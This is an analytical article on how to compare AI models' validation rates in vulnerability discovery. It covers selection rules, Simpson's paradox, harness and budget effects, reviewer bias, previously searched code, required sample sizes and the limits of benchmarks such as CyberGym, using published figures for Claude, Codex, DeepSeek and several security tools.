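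Heelan is right about users, as long as the filter is good and cheap. If each candidate costs $5 to test, finding a real flaw costs $10 when half of the candidates are real and $500 when 1% are, even though the filtered precision could be 95% in both cases. The unfiltered rate matters even more for flaws that software can't verify, such as missing permission checks, because a person then has to do the filtering. Schneier and Lie likewise wrote that if a model produced thousands of false alarms, skilled people would still have to sort through them.

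## When can validation rates be used to compare models?

Validation rates can be used to rank two models only if both models searched the same code under the same rules and the same reviewers judged the results. Published rates rarely meet these conditions. Lbath and colleagues built their grading framework partly because claims about AI systems are scattered across papers, vendor reports and disclosures, and readers can seldom compare them.

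The table lists five validation rates. Anthropic published the rate for several Claude models on its dashboard and the rate for Claude Opus 4.6 in its account of its work with Mozilla. Leano published the rate for Xint, Semgrep published the rate for Claude Code, and Galea Curmi and Wilde published the rate for DeepSeek.

| | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude models | Xint | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Code |
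|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation rate | 94.5% | 94.2% | 82.4% | 19.6% | 13.9% |
| Confirmed and checked | About 50 of 53 per run | 6,009 of 6,376 | 14 of 17 | 22 of 112 | 46 of 330 |
| Target code | One unnamed program | Open-source projects | OpenSSL | Firefox | 11 Python web applications |
| Selection rule | Everything the model kept after reviewing itself | Severe findings first | Critical findings only | Every report, including unvalidated crashes | Every finding |
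| Confirmation standard | A match with a known flaw, or a second model's review and a proof of concept | A security firm's verdict | A working proof of concept | A CVE from Mozilla | Researchers' review, often with a live test |
| Duplicates | Self-review removed many | Count as real | Not stated | Removed before reporting | Not stated |
| Harness | Open-source | Anthropic's own | Xint's own | Anthropic's own | Claude Code as sold |
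| Publisher | Two researchers | The model's developer | The tool's vendor | The model's developer | The vendor of a rival tool |

Claude models come second, fourth and fifth in this ranking. Their rates rose from 14% in 2025 to 94% in late 2026, and some of that rise probably reflects progress between versions. But Opus 4.6 would move from fourth place to first, with 100%, if the Firefox figure counted every real bug instead of every CVE. DeepSeek's lead of 0.3 points over the Claude models is far smaller than its own margin of error.

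### How the better model can have the lower rate

Suppose reviewers check 200 findings from each of two invented models.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Memory bugs | 171 of 180 (95%) | 39 of 40 (97.5%) |
| Logic flaws | 12 of 20 (60%) | 112 of 160 (70%) |
| All findings | 183 of 200 (91.5%) | 151 of 200 (75.5%) |

Model B has a higher validation rate than model A for both memory bugs and logic flaws, but model A's overall rate is 16 percentage points higher. This reversal, called Simpson's paradox, occurs because memory bugs are easier to report correctly and make up 90% of A's findings but only 20% of B's.

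The remedy is to give both models the same mix:

standardised rate = sum over all types of (share of that type in the common mix) × (the model's validation rate for that type)

If half of each model's findings were memory bugs and half were logic flaws, A would score 77.5% and B 83.8%. B would score 2.5 to 10 points higher than A with any mix that was the same for both.

In these samples, A's overall lead comes from the types of flaw it reports, not from how often it is right about a given type. The samples don't prove that B is better, because A's rate for logic flaws is based on only 20 findings, and two more confirmations would have raised it to B's rate.

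The unadjusted rate is still useful to a maintainer who receives A's whole list, 91.5% of which is correct. Someone choosing a model to look for missing permission checks should use the row for logic flaws, where B also found more than nine times as many as A.

### Budgets, versions, refusals and reviewers

A larger budget can move a validation rate in either direction. Spending it on rechecking candidates tends to raise the rate, while spending it on more searching can lower it, as repeated runs did in Heelan's experiment with o3. A more expensive setup can also be less precise. In Semgrep's 2026 benchmark, Anthropic's scanning product, Claude Security, cost $72.55 per real finding and had a precision of 63.6%. The same model with a carefully written prompt cost $0.77 per real finding and had a precision of 71.4%.

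A published rate may also combine findings from several models, as Anthropic's 94.2% does. If four fifths of the reviewed findings came from a model with a rate of 96% and the rest from one with a rate of 87%, the combined rate would be 94.2%, which is neither model's rate. A rate reported for a product such as "Claude Code" or "Codex" may also combine models, because the product's name stays the same when the model inside it changes.

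Safeguards can also make comparisons misleading, because AI developers train some models to refuse certain security requests or route those requests elsewhere. A refusal produces no finding, so it doesn't lower the validation rate. A model that refused to examine half of a program could keep a rate of 90% while finding half as many flaws. According to Semgrep, Anthropic designed its Claude Fable 5 model to switch to Claude Opus 4.8 for security tasks. A tester might therefore publish Opus 4.8's rate as Fable 5's. Selected partners with fewer restrictions might also get different results than members of the public using the same model.

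Reviewers who know which model wrote a report may trust a famous model more. Suppose 80% of the findings from each of two models are real, and reviewers wrongly reject 5% of those real findings. If they also wrongly accept 20% of the famous model's false findings but only 5% of the other's, the famous model's validation rate will be 80% and the other's 77%, a difference caused entirely by the reviewers' expectations.

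Publishers also choose what to report, and a programme that sends only its best findings will look better than one that sends everything. Lbath and colleagues' survey gives the share of reports that had led to a fix in several programmes. The share was 94% (82 of 87) for Google's Big Sleep agent, which sends a small number of selected reports, and 24% (506 of 2,118) for Patch the Planet, which sends reports in bulk. Lbath and colleagues warn that the programmes also differ in their targets and in the severity and age of their reports, so the way of reporting may not explain the whole gap.

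Vendors also choose which comparisons to publish. Semgrep reports that its product found 3.5 times as many real flaws as Claude Opus 4.8 did with a prompt. Endor Labs, another security company, reports that its product found 2.6 times as many as Claude and 3.5 times as many as Codex. Both results could be correct, but neither company would have had much reason to publish a test in which its product did worse than the others.

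### Code that somebody has already searched

Fixing flaws lowers the precision of the next scan, as in the earlier curl example, so a better model can have a lower validation rate than its predecessor.

Suppose a program has 60 easy flaws and 40 hard ones. An older model finds 50 of the easy ones and 10 of the hard ones, and raises 10 false alarms. The maintainers fix the 60 flaws it found. Then a newer model comes out that finds 90% of easy flaws and half of hard ones, and raises eight false alarms.

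| Scan | Real | False | Validation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model, original code | 60 | 10 | 86% |
| Newer model, repaired code | 24 | 8 | 75% |
| Newer model, original code | 74 | 8 | 90% |

The newer model is better in every respect, but anyone comparing the first two rows would conclude the opposite.

How much this matters depends on how often different finders reach the same flaws. In a 2017 estimate cited by Lbath and colleagues, the RAND Corporation put the share of secretly held flaws that other people rediscover each year at only about 5.7%. At that rate, one model's search would hardly affect the next, but Anthropic's reports of more frequent duplicates suggest that the rate is now higher.

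Researchers disagree about whether software eventually runs out of flaws to find. Lbath and colleagues cite one study that found no clear decline in mature software and another that found a decline in the operating system OpenBSD after years of audits. Software as a whole shows no sign of running out of flaws. The number of CVE records published each month rose from 4,302 in January 2026 to 16,949 in October. But a comparison between models can go wrong long before a project runs out of flaws, if somebody has already removed the ones that current models find easily.

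Testing both models on the old, unrepaired code avoids this problem, but once maintainers have published the fixes, a newer model's training data may include information about them. The safest choice is recent code that neither model has searched. Li and colleagues came close to this. For 21 of their 24 live projects and modules, they used versions dated after August 2025, the reported end of the training data for both GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

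### Claude Code and Codex in 2025

In a September 2025 test, Semgrep ran two coding agents on the same 11 applications, which contained more than 800,000 lines of Python in total. Claude Code used Claude Sonnet 4, and Codex used OpenAI's smaller o4-mini. Newer models have replaced both, so the results are out of date, but the method is still instructive. For each of six types of flaw in each application, Semgrep gave both agents the same prompt.

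| Type of flaw | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Ways around a login or permission check | 6 of 58 (10%) | 5 of 37 (14%) |
| Access to another user's records by changing an identifier | 13 of 59 (22%) | 0 of 5 |
| Access to files outside the permitted folder | 5 of 36 (14%) | 8 of 17 (47%) |
| SQL injection | 2 of 38 (5%) | 0 of 5 |
| Tricking the server into sending requests | 8 of 65 (12%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
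| Running a script in another visitor's browser | 12 of 74 (16%) | 0 of 28 |
| All findings | 46 of 330 (13.9%) | 21 of 115 (18.3%) |
| 95% interval | 10.6% to 18.1% | 12.3% to 26.3% |

Codex had the higher rate overall, but each agent led in three of the six types. If Codex had kept its own rate for each type but reported the same mix of types as Claude Code, its overall rate would have been 14.4%, almost the same as Claude Code's 13.9%. The raw gap could also be due to chance. If the two agents were equally precise, samples of this size would produce a gap at least this large more than a quarter of the time.

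That calculation treats the findings as independent, which they weren't. Ten of Claude Code's 13 real findings in the second row came from one application, where all its reports of that type were correct. In another application, all seven were wrong. A different choice of 11 applications could easily have changed the result.

Another run could also change the result. Semgrep scored one run of each agent, then repeated the search for flaws of the second type three times on three of the applications. In the application where Claude Code had done well, the three runs produced 3, 6 and 11 findings that only partly overlapped. If the scored run had produced three real findings there instead of ten, Claude Code's overall rate would have been 12.1%.

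Semgrep's prompt may also have affected the rates. Semgrep told the agents that somebody had already reported several flaws of the given type, and asked them to find them all. An agent that accepts this claim will keep looking until it has something to report, even in code with no such flaw. Two models may differ in how readily they accept the claim, and the test can't separate that from their skill at reading code.

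Claude Code and Codex can't be compared on cost either, because Semgrep couldn't track Codex's costs the way it tracked Claude Code's. Claude Code's main runs cost $114, or about $2.50 for each real flaw.

### A clearer result in 2026

Li and colleagues compared the same two products with newer models and found that Codex's warnings on live projects were right far more often than the other product's. Their results for each type of flaw show that the mix of flaw types doesn't explain the difference.

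| Type of flaw on live projects | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Memory leak (C and C++) | 9 of 11 | 1 of 7 |
| Use-after-free (C and C++) | 4 of 4 | 1 of 20 |
| Null-pointer error (C and C++) | 7 of 7 | 12 of 27 |
| Access to forbidden files (Java) | 5 of 7 | 4 of 8 |
| Command injection (Java) | 0 of 2 | 0 of 13 |
| Script injection (Java) | 5 of 6 | 2 of 23 |
| Code injection (Java) | 0 of 1 | 0 of 12 |
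| Resource leak (Java) | 5 of 6 | 8 of 21 |
| All warnings | 35 of 44 (80%) | 28 of 131 (21%) |
| 95% interval | 65% to 89% | 15% to 29% |

Codex had the higher rate for six types, and neither agent had any correct reports for the other two. The intervals are far apart, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference, even with samples this small. The number of real flaws is much weaker evidence of a difference. Codex found 35 and Claude Code found 28, 11 of them in one multimedia project.

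The size of Codex's lead depends on the programs tested and the standard for counting a warning as correct. On programs with known flaws, Codex led by 16 percentage points instead of 58. There, 165 of its 355 warnings matched a known flaw (46%), compared with 192 of Claude Code's 626 (31%). Li and colleagues counted any other warning about the affected files as false in that test, so warnings about real but unrecorded flaws may have lowered both rates. Claude Code's advantage in recall came entirely from Java, where it found 127 of 155 known flaws and Codex found 99. In C and C++, Codex found 66 of 110 and Claude Code found 65.

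The two tests used different programs, programming languages and prompts, and mostly different types of flaw, so their results don't show that Codex improved from 18% to 80% while Claude Code improved only from 14% to 21%.

Both tests compare products, each with its own model and harness. To compare models alone, a tester has to change the model and leave everything else as it was. Li and colleagues did this when they reran the specialised research tools with GPT-5.4. These totals come from their results:

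| Tool and target | Original model | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| RepoAudit, live C and C++ projects | 30 of 415 (7.2%), Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19 of 414 (4.6%) |
| KNighter, live C and C++ projects | 9 of 48 (18.8%), o3-mini | 12 of 270 (4.4%) |
| IRIS, known Java flaws | 43 of 801 (5.4%), GPT-4 | 33 of 443 (7.4%) |
| INFERROI, known Java leaks | 31 of 197 (15.7%), GPT-4 | 33 of 161 (20.5%) |

The validation rate rose in only two of the four tools when GPT-5.4 replaced much older models. In KNighter, where the model writes rules for a conventional analyser to apply, the rate fell by three quarters even though the number of real findings went up. In IRIS, the rate rose even though the tool found ten fewer known flaws. Only KNighter's change in rate is clearly larger than chance would produce.

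The harness made a much bigger difference. GPT-5.4 found 2 of the 110 known C and C++ flaws when it ran in RepoAudit and 66 when it ran in Codex. A ranking of models from one harness may therefore not hold in another.

### The same precision at a hundred times the cost

Semgrep's 2026 benchmark shows what a comparison of precision alone would miss:

| System | Precision | Recall | Cost per real finding |
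|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 with a prompt | 71.4% | 12.6% | $0.77 |
| GPT-5.5 with a prompt | 68.8% | 9.2% | $0.68 |
| Claude Security, running Opus 4.8 | 63.6% | 12.2% | $72.55 |
| Semgrep Multimodal, running Opus 4.8 | 69.4% | 43.5% | $0.62 |

The four precisions are within eight points of one another, while recall varies nearly fivefold and cost more than 100-fold. Semgrep attributes this to models being good at assessing a given piece of code but bad at selecting where to look. Its own product uses conventional analysis to list the places worth examining and gives them to the model one at a time.

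Semgrep doesn't publish the number of findings behind each percentage, so readers can't calculate confidence intervals. Its changes to the prompt roughly doubled the models' recall and cut its own product's lead over them from seven or eight times to 3.5 times. The lead might have shrunk further if a rival had written the prompt, and the same doubt applies to almost any vendor's benchmark.

### A fair test

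A fair comparison of two models would follow these steps:

1. Choose recent versions of many projects, and give both models exactly the same ones. Leave out projects that either developer has already searched.
2. Run both models in the same harness. Then run each in the harness its developer recommends, since a shared harness may suit one model better.
3. Give both the same budget, in money or in time. Record every refusal and every occasion when another model answered instead.
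4. Fix the reporting rule in advance, for example that each model puts forward its 20 strongest findings for each project. Otherwise the more cautious model will have the higher rate.
5. Merge duplicates across both models before the review. A flaw that both models report then gets one verdict, which counts for both.
6. Rewrite all the reports in one format and shuffle them, so that the reviewers can't tell which model wrote which. Mix in some reports already known to be right or wrong, to measure the reviewers' own mistakes.
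7. Repeat the whole search several times and publish the results of each run.
8. Publish the precision for each type of flaw, together with the number of distinct real flaws, their severity, and the cost of both searching and checking.

The fourth step is the hardest. A limit of 20 findings per project would hide the strength of a model that can find 200 real flaws in a large project. Testers could instead ask each model for a full ranked list and report the precision of the first 20, 50 and 200 findings.

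Endor Labs follows parts of this procedure. Its researchers combined the real findings from all the tested tools, removed duplicates by hand, added flaws they found themselves, and ran the AI tools several times. But they scored each tool only on the languages and projects it supports, so two tools' recall figures may refer to different sets of flaws, which does not satisfy the first step.

### How many findings a comparison needs

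Small differences between high rates take a surprising amount of checking to establish. The usual formula for the number of independent findings needed from each model is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the true precisions of the two models. The value 1.96 limits the risk of declaring a difference where none exists to 5%, counting errors in either direction. The value 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real, which statisticians call a power of 80%. For precisions of 90% and 94%:

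*n* = 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.0564) / 0.0016 ≈ 720

| Precisions to tell apart | Checked findings needed per model |
|---|---|
| 80% and 94% | About 90 |
| 90% and 94% | About 720 |
| 13.9% and 18.3% (Semgrep's agents in 2025) | About 1,130 |
| 90% and 92% | About 3,200 |
| 94.2% and 94.5% (the Claude models and DeepSeek) | About 93,000 |

Detecting a difference half as large requires checking about four times as many findings. Semgrep's 330 and 115 findings were too few to confirm the gap it observed, and no realistic amount of checking would settle whether the Claude models or DeepSeek should rank first in the opening table.

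The formula assumes independent findings. If each project supplies ten findings and their verdicts are as similar as in the earlier example of correlated findings, the effective sample size shrinks by a factor of 2.8, so the number of findings required rises from 720 to about 2,000. Testing both models on the same projects offsets part of this increase, because an unusually difficult project then lowers both rates.

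Collecting 720 findings is even harder with a cautious model, because it reports fewer per project. Codex produced 44 warnings on Li and colleagues' 24 live projects and modules, so at that rate it would need about 390 projects and modules to produce 720. Xint's researchers usually spend 15 to 20 minutes reviewing a finding, so 720 findings would take one person 180 to 240 hours per model.

For many buyers, distinguishing a 90% validation rate from a 94% one isn't worth the expense. In a list of 1,000 findings, the difference is 40 false alarms. The difference in how many real flaws the models find is often larger and easier to establish.

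### What CyberGym can add

Benchmarks of known vulnerabilities avoid many of these difficulties. CyberGym, for example, tests whether a model can reproduce such vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs. Every model gets the same tasks, so nobody has to choose which findings to check or account for earlier fixes that made the remaining vulnerabilities harder to find.

Such scores can also be used to track models over time. Using twelve security benchmarks, Lbath and colleagues estimate that open-weight models reach the scores of closed models about eight months later. From published results on real software, they estimate that open-weight models took longer, about 14 months, to match the first system that found flaws on its own with expert precision. They call the 14-month figure an upper bound because it depends on when someone first documented each result.

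But a CyberGym score is the share of tasks that a model completes, and each task contains a real flaw, so the score doesn't measure precision. A model could get full marks even if it raised a false alarm about every harmless program. The score doesn't measure recall in the ordinary sense either, because reproducing a flaw that somebody has already identified is easier than finding it among millions of lines of code. Lbath and colleagues therefore treat such results as complementary evidence and record them separately from results on real software.

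Memorisation is another problem. Models train on public code and public descriptions of its flaws, so a model may recall a flaw instead of finding it by analysing the code. Semgrep raises this objection to CVE-based tests in general and is even more critical of deliberately vulnerable teaching applications, where a file name or comment may reveal the flaw.

A benchmark also stops distinguishing between models once they can solve nearly all of it. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 was close to that point on CyberGym in late 2025. The company then built a harder test from old Firefox CVEs, but Claude Opus 4.6 reproduced a high percentage of those too. Because some of them might have been in the training data, Anthropic had the model look for unknown flaws in the current version of Firefox. Opus 4.6 found 22 real vulnerabilities that it couldn't have memorized, but without a fixed set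 of tasks to give other models, that count isn't a score that can be compared with theirs.
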